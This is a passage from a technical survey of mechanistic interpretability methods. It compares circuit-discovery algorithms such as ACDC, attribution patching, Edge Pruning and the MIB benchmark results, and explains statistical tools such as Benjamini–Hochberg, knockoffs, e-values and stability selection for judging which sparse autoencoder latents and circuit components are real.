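By default, ACDC processes higher-numbered heads first, so which of the two heads it keeps depends on an arbitrary numbering. Conmy and colleagues built such a pair into a toy transformer, and ACDC recovered only one of them. The order also affected their results on a real two-layer model. Even so, ACDC improves on ablating each head separately in the intact model, which would have removed both. ACDC keeps one because it tests each edge with the earlier deletions still in place.

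The same feature can also let small losses add up, because step 4 compares each deletion with the current circuit, not with the full model. With τ at 0.01, it would accept fifty deletions that each raise the divergence by 0.009, for a total increase of 0.45.

On a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. Its success depends heavily on the settings. Conmy and colleagues treated the edges of hand-found circuits as correct and measured how well ACDC separated them from the rest. On IOI, the AUROC was 0.869 when ACDC used KL divergence and 0.589 when it optimised the logit difference. On the later-year task, the same change lowered the AUROC from 0.853 to 0.461, which is worse than chance. Conmy and colleagues point out that the hand-found circuits are an imperfect reference,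 because the people who drew them probably included some unnecessary edges and missed some important ones. ACDC also tends to miss the heads that push against the right answer, and in the IOI task it recovered them only at very small thresholds.

A search through many sets might also find one that reproduces the behaviour by luck. To check, the researchers shuffled a small model's weights so that it could no longer do its task, then used each algorithm to look for a subset that imitated the original. All the algorithms did much worse than on the trained model. Two competing methods still had some success, which suggests that they are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

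### Scoring every connection with one gradient

ACDC tests edges one by one, and each test means running the model on the whole set of prompts. Attribution patching replaces those tests with an estimate. Let a be the clean value of an activation, a′ its corrupted value and L the measure of interest, such as the logit difference. To a first approximation, the effect of patching is the size of the change times the slope:

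L(a′) − L(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

Two forward runs give a and a′ for every part of the model, and one backward run gives all the slopes. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied this method to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. On average, it recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand better than earlier algorithms did, including ACDC. In statistical selection, this method would be called a filter because it scores each edge separately. The researcher tests the edges as a set only at the end, by running the model with the top-scoring edges and measuring faithfulness.

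The slope at one point can be misleading. In the two-head example, write the output as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), which is 1 if either head is at 1. With both at 1, a small change in either does nothing, so both slopes are zero and attribution patching gives both heads a score of zero. A method called EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the slope over several inputs on the way from the corrupted prompt x′ to the clean prompt x:

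score = (a′ − a) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂a, with the slope taken at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1 to m

Suppose both heads rise together from 0 to 1 along this path. The output rises with slope 1 in each head until both reach one half, then stays flat. The average slope is about one half for each head, so they get equal credit. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the purpose of this change as greater faithfulness. Each additional step along the path requires one more backward pass.

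The same arithmetic extends to SAE latents. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues score latents instead of whole heads and keep those above a threshold. If latent i has strength fᵢ on the clean prompt and fᵢ′ on the corrupted one, and its direction is dᵢ, the estimated effect of patching it is

(fᵢ′ − fᵢ) × (dᵢ · ∂L/∂x)

where x is the activation that the SAE rewrites. A latent that falls from 3 to 0, with a slope of 0.2 along its direction, has an estimated effect of −0.6. The result is a circuit whose parts a person can try to label, and Marks and colleagues went on to use such circuits to edit a classifier.

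### Filtering first and searching afterwards

A fast filter can narrow down the edges before a more careful search. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) first uses attribution patching with a lenient threshold, so that edges with modest scores are kept. It then applies Edge Pruning, a slower method that learns which of the remaining edges to keep. The comparison below is for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with each method removing about 94% of the edges. Accuracy means agreement with the circuit found by hand.

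| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.698 | 3.13 | – | 4 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 |

The hybrid takes 46% less time than Edge Pruning and loses little accuracy, though it is still about 400 times slower than attribution patching. The S-inhibition heads illustrate the benefit of the extra time. They work by changing what the name movers do, so they get low scores individually, and attribution patching drops some of them when it removes 94% of the edges by itself. The hybrid kept all four because its first stage removed fewer edges and its second stage evaluated the remaining edges together. Gu and colleagues tested only this task and this model, and did not tune the first stage's threshold. A stricter threshold would save more time but could remove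 the same heads.

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) addresses a different bottleneck, the cost of writing and checking a description for each latent. The aim is therefore to find the shortest list of latents that still reproduces the behaviour. The paper uses cross-layer transcoders, which are SAE-like dictionaries whose latents write directly into several later layers. Its basic score is the latent formula above, summed over all the places where a latent writes, and the method keeps the K highest-scoring latents for each prompt.

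Next, they re-rank the latents near the cut-off by how well these combine with latents already on the list. If R is how much of the behaviour a set recovers, the synergy of latents b and c is

Syn(b, c) = R({b, c}) − R({b}) − R({c})

The synergy is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 if both latents are necessary, and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 if either is enough. For each borderline latent, Chen and colleagues sample eight partners from the secure part of the list, take the median synergy and, if it is positive, add a multiple of it to the latent's score. They ignore negative values, so a redundant latent keeps its gradient-based score.

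In Llama 3.2 1B, this recovered a latent that fires on tokens starting with "J". The latent had fallen just below the cut-off, even though it strengthened a later latent for given names. Its strongest negative interaction was with a latent for "Jacob", which carries much of the same information.

Re-ranking helped only with short lists of latents. On IOI with K = 50, it lowered the KL divergence from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama and from 0.91 to 0.82 in Gemma 2 2B. Matching those results with the basic score took 75 latents per prompt. At K = 200, re-ranking made no difference in either model. The circuits were also far from faithful. In Llama, 50 latents recovered 30% of the logit difference and 200 recovered 43%.

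Chen and colleagues included an ACDC-style baseline that patches one latent at a time. With 50 latents in Gemma, it reached 0.81, slightly better than their own method, but it hardly improved with more latents. Other latents compensated for most single replacements, and only about 185 latents per prompt on average had any measurable effect, so the baseline chose any beyond those at random. This is the two-head problem on a larger scale, and it supports the argument that causal tests of one unit at a time miss much of what a model uses.

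### Learning which connections to keep

Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues published in 2024, is an embedded method: it makes the selection part of an optimisation. Each edge e gets a number zₑ between 0 and 1, and the receiving component sees a blend of the clean and corrupted values:

zₑ · a + (1 − zₑ) · a′

Gradient descent then adjusts all the numbers together to keep D(G‖H) low while turning off a required share of edges, 94% in the comparison above. At the end, each zₑ becomes 0 or 1. Because the numbers change together, the method can keep an edge that matters only in combination with others. Gu and colleagues report that it has scaled to CodeLlama-13B, which is about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small.

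The pressure to remove edges also limits what the method can find. Once A is in the circuit, B adds nothing to faithfulness and uses up some of the allowed edges, so the best solution leaves B out. Conmy and colleagues found that an older mask-learning method likewise recovered only one of the two heads in their toy transformer.

Masks on edges require a lot of computation when the components are SAE latents. Two dictionaries of 16,384 latents each have about 268 million possible edges between them, and each edge needs its own learned number. A mask on the latents themselves would need only 32,768 numbers, but it wouldn't show which latents feed into which.

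Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid both masks and interventions. Their method, CircuitLasso, runs the model once on each input, records the latents at an earlier location (Zᵢ) and a later one (Zⱼ), and predicts the second from the first by linear regression with an L1 penalty:

minimise ‖Zⱼ − AᵀZᵢ‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The nonzero entries of A are the edges of the circuit. The method needs no backward passes, and its optimisation has a single best value, so it cannot get stuck at a poor one as mask learning can. Yin and colleagues report that, on a benchmark of models with known circuits, CircuitLasso recovered the correct edges as well as attribution patching and EAP-IG did, in much less time. They have applied it to models with up to 9 billion parameters.

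But CircuitLasso gives up the main principle of the circuit-search view, because it never runs the model with a candidate set. Two latents can be correlated because something outside the regression affects both, so Yin and colleagues claim to find only a skeleton of dependencies, not causal effects. They acknowledge that mask learning maximises faithfulness directly while their method does not, and they leave an experimental comparison to future work.

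### Standings on the MIB benchmark

Each of these methods looks good in the paper that introduced it, usually on IOI and often with its own version of faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a shared benchmark with fixed prompts, fixed corrupted prompts and a private test set. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Faithfulness is a ratio:

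f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to the corrupted prompt, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component patched. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full model.

A single circuit's score would depend on the size the researcher chose, so MIB tests a series of circuits, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and computes two integrals over k, the share of edges in the circuit. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is ∫ f(Cₖ) dk, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, and 0 is best. CMD is closer to what Wang and colleagues meant by faithfulness, because it penalises a circuit for doing either better or worse than the model.

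*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the standings after an open competition that produced eight new circuit methods from three teams. The table gives the CMD for selected methods and tasks.

| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, IOI | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, colours | Llama 3.1 8B, colours | Llama 3.1 8B, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
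| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, path through inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, path through activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – | – |
| Sign filter with integer programming | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 | – |

The hybrid ensemble averages the scores of attribution patching, the two versions of EAP-IG, and an Edge Pruning run that starts from EAP-IG's scores. The entry in the last row discards edges whose score changes sign when the researchers resample the training prompts, then chooses the final set of edges by integer programming, an exact optimisation method, instead of greedy search.

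On IOI in GPT-2 small, the methods' distances are so close to zero that the task now hardly separates them. On both Llama tasks, which are harder, plain attribution patching has the lowest distance of any listed method. The sign filter, which is among the best on IOI, scores 0.45 on Llama's colour questions, and the hybrid ensemble has no entries for the larger models. The refinements therefore help on the small models where their inventors developed them, but there is little evidence yet that they help on an 8-billion-parameter model.

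The hybrid ensemble has the highest CPR on the IOI task with GPT-2, at 2.43. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score 1, so the ensemble's circuits give the right name a much larger advantage than GPT-2 does. A circuit can do this by leaving out heads that reduce that advantage. Such a circuit is useful for finding the components that support the right answer, but it describes the whole model's behaviour poorly.

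Mueller and colleagues ran a second competition that bears on whether to search over latents at all. They tested which units best isolate a variable in the computation, such as the country a city is in. A supervised method that learns a direction for the chosen variable did best, and SAE latents did no better than the plain coordinates of the activation.

### Tests and proofs for a fixed circuit

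After a search produces a circuit, researchers still need to judge how far to trust it. Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into formal statistical tests: whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. They applied the tests to six published circuits. The circuits built into models by hand met the criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

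Such tests still depend on the prompts in the sample. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, aim for guarantees that hold for every input in a continuous region. For an input xⱼ, such as an image, the region contains every z within a distance ε of it. A circuit is input-robust if, for all such z,

‖f_C(z) − f_M(z)‖ ≤ δ

where f_C and f_M are the outputs of the circuit and the model, δ is a fixed tolerance, and the rest of the network stays at constant values. To prove this, they join the circuit and the model into one network with a shared input and give it to a verifier, a program that computes bounds on what a network can output. If the verifier can bound the difference by δ, no input in the region breaks the circuit. A second guarantee covers the patched values. It requires the circuit to stay within δ of the model whatever values the rest of the network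 could take on inputs from the region, which removes the choice between zeros, averages and samples.

Hadad and colleagues also show that "minimal" has several meanings. For example, a network might combine three parts by XOR, where the first part outputs x₂ and the other two both output x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing any single part changes the output, but removing both copies of x₁ together does not. A greedy search that removes one part at a time therefore stops at three parts, even though the first part alone is enough.

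Researchers can make a stronger claim about which components a circuit needs if they run more checks. ACDC makes a single pass, which takes 1,000 checks for 1,000 components and can leave in a component that later deletions made unnecessary. Repeating the pass until every remaining component is necessary takes up to about a million checks. A binary search takes only about ten, but it guarantees only that at least one component in the circuit is necessary.

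When every check is a formal proof, running this many checks is practical only on networks that a verifier can handle. Hadad and colleagues ran their experiments on standard vision models from the verification literature. In these models, arbitrarily small changes could break the faithfulness of circuits that had passed ordinary sampling tests. They did not test a language model, so the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has no such guarantee.

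## The case for treating selection as statistical inference

Testing 32,768 latents at the 5% level gives about 1,638 false positives even if none of the latents is related to the concept. If 200 are relevant and the test catches them all, it selects about 1,828 latents, 89% of which are irrelevant. Neither a ranking of latents nor a circuit's faithfulness score provides such an error rate. Researchers who take a statistical approach treat a selected unit as an estimate from a limited sample of text, and they think anyone who reports one should also report how often the method selects irrelevant units.

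The 5% level refers to the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the latent is irrelevant. The strictest remedy is to make even one false positive unlikely by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 32,768 latents would then need a p-value below about 1.5 in a million, and many real but modest effects would fail. A common compromise is to limit the false discovery rate (FDR). With V false positives among R selected units,

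FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

The standard way to do this is the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure of 1995. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/K, and selects the first k. Among 1,000 latents with α = 0.05, if only one latent has a small p-value, BH selects it only if that p-value is at most 0.00005. If twenty latents have p-values of 0.001 or less, BH selects all twenty.

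The guarantee for BH requires the p-values to be independent or to have a certain kind of positive dependence. Latents that fire on overlapping text may satisfy neither condition. *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) reports that arbitrary dependence can, in the worst case, inflate the FDR by a factor of up to roughly ln K, where K is the number of tests. For 32,768 latents the factor is about 10, which would turn a 5% target into an FDR of about 50%. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) notes that the FDR of BH usually stays below its target in practice, but that correlated tests make the actual share of false positives vary widely. Many samples produce no discoveries, and a few produce lists with a much higher share of false positives than the target.

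### Choosing and judging on the same data

An error rate also means little if the researcher measures it on the same data used to select the unit. If 32,768 latents each fire at random on half of all texts, a given latent will match the labels on 15 texts with probability 1/2¹⁵, or 1/32,768. On average, one of the latents will therefore match all 15 labels by chance.

Cross-validation may not expose this latent. In cross-validation, a researcher holds out part of the data, fits a predictor to the rest, scores it on the held-out part, and repeats this with other parts. But if the researcher used all 15 texts to choose the latent, it will be right on every held-out text. To avoid this, the researcher can choose the latent again in each round, using only the other 14 texts. About two latents will match all 14 labels, and each has only a 50% chance of getting the fifteenth right.

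Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, found this problem in cancer diagnosis, where published rules seemed to need only a few genes to classify tissue samples without error. When they selected the genes inside the cross-validation on two published datasets, the error was no longer zero. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* lists a fairly large number of publications that still selected genes outside the cross-validation. In an experiment in *A scale space approach for unsupervised feature selection in mass spectra classification*, this bias produced perfect classification on completely fake data.

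Some interpretability researchers now separate the two steps, as the neutrino study did with its five-part split. The experiments in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) use 60% of 1,200 text sequences to train an SAE, 20% to score its latents and 20% to test the consequences of removing them. They also revealed a score that rewards scanty evidence. It divides a token's frequency when the latent fires by its frequency overall. If the text has N tokens and the latent fires on T of them, including all c occurrences of some rare token, the score is

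(c/T) / (c/N) = N/T

The number of occurrences cancels out. Among latents of this kind, the one that fires least often gets the highest score, even though it is the one the researcher knows the least about.

### Knockoffs

Fresh data doesn't help with correlated latents. A latent that carries no information of its own may still track sentiment because it tends to fire alongside one that does, and it will go on tracking sentiment in every new sample. Candès and colleagues therefore use a stricter definition of irrelevance. Latent Xⱼ is null if it adds nothing to what all the other latents already reveal about the label Y:

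Y is independent of Xⱼ, given all the other latents

Both inputs to XOR are relevant under this definition, because once b is known, a determines y. A test of this null hypothesis can therefore find pairs that a filter discards.

Model-X knockoffs, the method in *Panning for Gold*, test it by giving each latent an artificial twin, X̃ⱼ, to compete with. The twins need two properties. They must carry no information about the label beyond what the real latents carry, which is automatic if the researcher makes them without looking at the labels. They must also have the swap property: exchanging any group of latents with their twins leaves the joint distribution unchanged. With three latents, exchanging the second and third means that

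(X₁, X₂, X₃, X̃₁, X̃₂, X̃₃) and (X₁, X̃₂, X̃₃, X̃₁, X₂, X₃)

have the same distribution.

A shuffled copy of a latent is a simpler control, but it fails this requirement. Suppose latent 2 carries the sentiment signal and latent 1 only correlates with latent 2 at 0.5. A shuffled copy of latent 1 has no correlation with latent 2, so the real latent 1 would score higher and look relevant. A knockoff of latent 1 keeps the 0.5 correlation, which removes this unfair advantage. The knockoff should otherwise resemble its original as little as possible, because the comparison can't distinguish near-copies.

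For latents that follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution with covariance matrix Σ, the knockoffs also have covariance Σ among themselves, and their covariance with the originals is Σ − diag(s), where a larger s makes each knockoff less like its original. In the example, if each latent has variance 1, s can be anything up to 1. Setting s to 0.8 gives latent 1 a correlation of 0.2 with its knockoff and leaves its correlation of 0.5 with latent 2 unchanged.

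The researcher then fits one model that predicts the label from all the latents and all the knockoffs together, such as a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. With βⱼ as the weight of latent j and β̃ⱼ as the weight of its knockoff, the statistic is

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

Exchanging a latent with its knockoff reverses the sign of W. For a null latent, the exchange makes no difference to the distribution of the data, so W is as likely to be negative as positive, like the toss of a fair coin. A relevant latent tends to have a positive W. The number of latents at or below −t therefore estimates how many null latents are at or above t. The knockoff+ rule turns this estimate into a threshold, τ, which is the smallest t among the observed values of |W| for which

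(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / max(1, number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

Knockoff+ selects every latent with W ≥ τ. If 40 latents are at or above t and 3 are at or below −t, the ratio is (1 + 3)/40 = 0.1, which passes at q = 0.1. The extra 1 in the numerator keeps the expected share of false positives at or below q for any sample size, however the label depends on the latents. It also prevents knockoff+ from returning a very short list. At q = 0.1, it selects either no latents or at least ten, because with nine the ratio would be at least 1/9, which is more than 0.1.

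### 129 latents for sentiment

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs to an SAE on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The data were 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled as positive or negative. The SAE has 32,768 latents, but estimating their covariances requires more sentences than latents, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation.

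At q = 0.1 the threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. At most 11 latents can therefore have had a W of −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would raise the ratio to 0.101. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents he examined carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. He also suggests that a researcher can report that at most 10% of the 129 are false. But the 10% limit applies to the average over repeated samples, so more than 10% of a particular list can be false.

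The 75% figure doesn't follow from the method, because knockoffs limit false positives but not the number of relevant latents that miss the threshold. There appear to be some in Enkhbayar's data. Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive and 180 were negative or zero. If null latents fall on either side of zero equally often, no more than about 180 of the 332 should be null, so at least about 150 latents are relevant. If a tenth of the selected list is false, it contains only about 116 relevant latents.

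A latent is null if it adds no information about the outcome once the other latents are known, so even a predictive latent can be null. Candès and colleagues give an example with three variables in which X₃ = X₁ − X₂ and the outcome depends on X₁ + X₂. Any two of the variables determine the third, so all three are null. Two identical latents for "terrible" would also both be null, although either alone would predict a bad review. Kohavi and John would have called these latents weakly relevant.

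Null latents get negative W statistics by chance, but Enkhbayar also reads the most negative ones as a sign that those latents are misleading. The selected latents' average W is 5.4 times the average magnitude of W among the rest, but this is uninformative because he selected them for having a high W.

A more serious problem is that the knockoffs don't match the distribution of the real latents. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian with the same covariances, but latents are never negative and are often exactly zero. The latent with the third-highest W was active on only 5.2% of inputs, while its knockoff is almost never exactly zero and is often negative, so the two columns are easy to tell apart. Swapping them changes the joint distribution, and without the swap property there is no guarantee that the sign of a null latent's W behaves like a fair coin flip. Enkhbayar's abstract describes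 the Gaussian as a surrogate, but he later claims that the guarantee doesn't require normality. Candès and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that knockoffs tolerate some error in the assumed distribution. Simulations with sparse, non-negative variables would be needed to test whether they tolerate an error this large.

He also used a single value of s for all 512 latents, limited to twice the smallest eigenvalue of the estimated covariance matrix. Two nearly identical latents make that eigenvalue tiny, so every knockoff would closely resemble its original and relevant latents would be harder to detect.

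The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% adds little support, because Enkhbayar measured it on the sentences he had used to fit the classifier. He describes its inputs as all 512 latents plus their knockoffs in the text, but as the selected latents alone in a figure caption. Ambroise and McLachlan's correction would require him to repeat both the selection and the fitting without the sentences used for scoring.

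### A small p-value for a latent the model does not need

Even with perfect knockoffs, the analysis would only test whether features are associated with the labels. Human readers decided which reviews were positive, and the analysis doesn't use Pythia's own predictions. Enkhbayar acknowledges that a feature associated with a label may not be causally important.

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) show that a latent can pass a strict statistical test even when its label has no obvious connection to the task. They gave GPT-2 small 300 IOI prompts, of which it answered 79.7% correctly, and compared the activations of 24,576 latents on right and wrong answers. They used Holm's correction, a refinement of dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, and 146 latents passed. The strongest, whose published label is "cryptographic keys",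 was about 56 times as active on wrong answers as on right ones, with a corrected p-value below 10⁻¹⁰.

The latent responded to the word "keys". In 45 of the prompts, one person gives the other "the keys", and GPT-2 small got 42 of those wrong, compared with 19 of the other 255. Setting the latent to zero on those 45 prompts reduced the number of correct answers from three to two. When the researchers generated new prompts, "the keys" remained difficult in all five versions, but this latent had the largest effect size in only one. The tiny p-value was calculated as if the 45 prompts were separate pieces of evidence, although all of them repeat one word. Any latent that responds to that word would pass the correction too.

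*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) explains why no score computed from activations and labels can by itself determine the effect of steering. Two networks can give the same outputs for every activation that ordinary text produces, but differ along a direction in which ordinary text never moves the activations. Every correlation, probe weight and p-value is the same for both networks, yet steering along that direction affects them differently. In the paper's data, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the span of the observed activations, partly because the analysis used groups of at most 11 prompts, whose activations span at most ten dimensions.

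Guo and colleagues compared two ways to predict what happens when a researcher sets one latent to zero. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, a linear probe gave the right direction of change in 17–35% of the ablations that had any effect, and a gradient calculated as in attribution patching gave it in 91–97%. The probe can score below 50% because it uses only the last token and predicts no change if the latent doesn't fire there. In one example, BH had selected 39 latents for questions about languages. Removing the top-ranked one barely changed Gemma 2 9B's probability of "Turkish" as the language of Turkey, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

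One response is to control the same error rate but test the effect of an intervention. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) does this by ablating latents that respond to a single vocabulary item and applying the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure to the results.

### Tests that a researcher can stop at any time

In ablation experiments, researchers may run 100 prompts, check the p-value, and run 100 more if it isn't yet small enough. But an ordinary p-value assumes that they fixed the number of prompts in advance. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated studies with no real effect and found that stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gave false positives in 37.6% of them.

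Khera avoids this by using e-values instead of p-values. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (2026), tests whether each latent is causally necessary by comparing outputs in paired ablation experiments. An e-value is a non-negative quantity E whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true:

E[E] ≤ 1 under the null hypothesis

It works like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. In a simple version, which may differ from Khera's, the researcher starts with 1 unit of wealth. On each prompt, they bet half their current wealth that removing the latent will lower the logit of the right answer more than removing a control latent will. If the latent is no different from the control, the bet wins half the time. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5, so the average factor is 1. Eight wins in a row bring the wealth to 1.5⁸, or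 about 25.6. Wealth that high is unlikely in a fair game, so it is evidence that removing the latent has a larger effect than removing the control.

Ville's inequality states that, under the null hypothesis, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A researcher who rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false positive, even if they check the result after every prompt. In the simulation where repeatedly checking a p-value gave a false positive rate of 37.6%, the rate for e-values was about 2%.

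Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, uses the same kind of game to put an interval around a score from 0 to 1, such as the share of the clean behaviour that a patch restores. To test whether the true average is m, the wealth after n prompts is

Kₙ(m) = Πₜ (1 + λₜ(Bₜ − m))

where Bₜ is the score on prompt t and λₜ is the size of the bet, which may depend on earlier prompts but not on the current one. The interval consists of every m for which the wealth has not reached 1/α. Compared with a simpler interval that ignores how variable the scores are, this one needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs to certify a result in Asiaee's experiments. On IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, some apparent differences between methods turned out to lack statistical support.

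Khera has many latents to test, so the e-values need a correction too. The one he uses is e-BH, which Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, proposed as a counterpart to BH. It sorts the K e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which

k-th largest e-value ≥ K/(αk)

and selects the first k. With 89 candidates and α = 0.05, selecting one latent takes an e-value of 1,780, while selecting six takes six e-values of at least 297. In the betting game, an unbroken run of 15 wins is enough to exceed 297.

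Unlike BH, e-BH limits the FDR however the latents depend on one another, and the proof is short. If e-BH selects R latents, each has an e-value of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αeᵢ/K for each of them. The share of false positives is the sum of 1/R over the selected null latents, and it can't be larger than α/K times the sum of the e-values of all null latents. If there are K₀ of these, their e-values sum to at most K₀ on average. Hence

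FDR ≤ αK₀/K

The proof uses only the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, which holds even when the terms are correlated. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives the bound in this form. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) adds that the bound still holds when the researcher uses the results so far to decide which hypotheses to test further and when to stop. This flexibility suits ablation experiments, where it makes sense to test promising latents on more prompts. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies e-BH to another adaptive search, in which one language model looks for behaviours in another.

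e-BH has lower power than BH, meaning that it misses more real effects. In one simulated case from *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, with 20 independent tests and three real effects, BH found about 1.5 of the three on average and e-BH found 0.43. BH is the better choice when dependence is mild and the sample size is fixed. The loss of power matters less when more prompts are easy to get, because wealth in the betting game can grow exponentially with the number of prompts. A first discovery takes 19 straight wins among 89 candidates and 34 among 32,768.

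Khera first tried the procedure on an artificial task with known answers. It made no false discoveries in ten runs at α = 0.05, and it found latents with larger effects more often than those with smaller ones. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it selected 6 of 89 candidate latents, and five of the six have published descriptions that fit the task. Knockoffs with a Gaussian fit selected none on the same data.

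The comparison with knockoffs is less decisive than it looks. Knockoffs select latents that add information about a label, whereas Khera's test selects latents whose removal matters. If he used the knockoff+ rule at the same level of 0.05, it couldn't have returned a list of six however good the fit, because it selects either at least 20 latents or none at that level. His test's error guarantee covers only the 89 candidates, and only if the prompts for the test played no part in choosing them. A low error rate doesn't imply large effects. With enough prompts, the wealth can grow for a latent whose removal makes a tiny but consistent difference, so a minimum effect like the one in the neutrino study is still useful. Like other tests of single units, Khera's can also miss a latent that has a backup.

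### Repeating the selection on random subsamples

Error rates are also available for methods that don't produce p-values or e-values at all, such as a greedy search or an L1 regression. Meinshausen and Bühlmann described one way to get them in *Stability Selection* (2010). They draw many random halves of the data, run the selection on each half, and keep the variables that appear in at least a share π of the runs, where π is more than one half. If there are p variables and the method selects q of them on average in each run (q is now a count, not an FDR level), then under two assumptions

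expected number of false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With p = 10,000 latents, q = 100 and π = 0.9, the bound is 10,000 / (0.8 × 10,000) = 1.25.

The bound contains a square because an irrelevant latent must be selected by chance in two independent runs. If all irrelevant latents are equally likely to be selected and the method does no worse than random guessing, an irrelevant latent is selected in a single run with probability at most 100/10,000, or 1%. Two halves with no texts in common are independent samples, so it is selected in both runs with probability at most 0.01%. A latent that appears in 90% of all runs is missing from 10%, so it must appear in both halves of at least 80% of such pairs. By Markov's inequality, the probability that an irrelevant latent does this is at most 0.0001/0.8 = 0.000125, and multiplying by 10,000 latents gives the bound of 1.25.

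The bound limits the expected number of false selections, so its usefulness depends on the length of the list. An expected 1.25 errors is a minor flaw in a list of 50 latents but a serious one in a list of five. Some SAE latents are also probably easier to select by mistake than others, since some fire on most texts and others on almost none. An irrelevant latent that correlates with a relevant one will keep being selected. Subsampling also can't remove a quirk of the whole dataset. Nearly any half of Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's 300 prompts would include many with "the keys", so the "cryptographic keys" latent would probably have looked very stable.

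Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use random subsamples to deal with circuits that change when a researcher changes a few examples, or even just paraphrases the prompts. Their method can be wrapped around any algorithm that finds circuits, and it has four steps:

1. Take the examples that define the concept, such as photographs of crocodiles, and delete each one with a fixed probability, 60% in the vision experiments.
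2. Run the algorithm on what remains and record which components it puts in the circuit.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and estimate how often each component appears, allowing for sampling error.
4. Keep a component if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, here 95%. Exclude it if it is absent from more than 95%, and otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out of the circuit.

The guarantee comes from the deletions. If someone replaces one photograph, 60% of the random subsamples don't contain it and are the same as before. At most 40% of the votes can change, so a component with more than 95% of the votes keeps more than 55%. For r changes, the subsamples that avoid all of them make up a share of p_delʳ, where p_del is the deletion probability. The component is certain to keep its majority as long as τ − (1 − p_delʳ) is at least one half, which gives the largest certified number of changes:

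r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del ⌋

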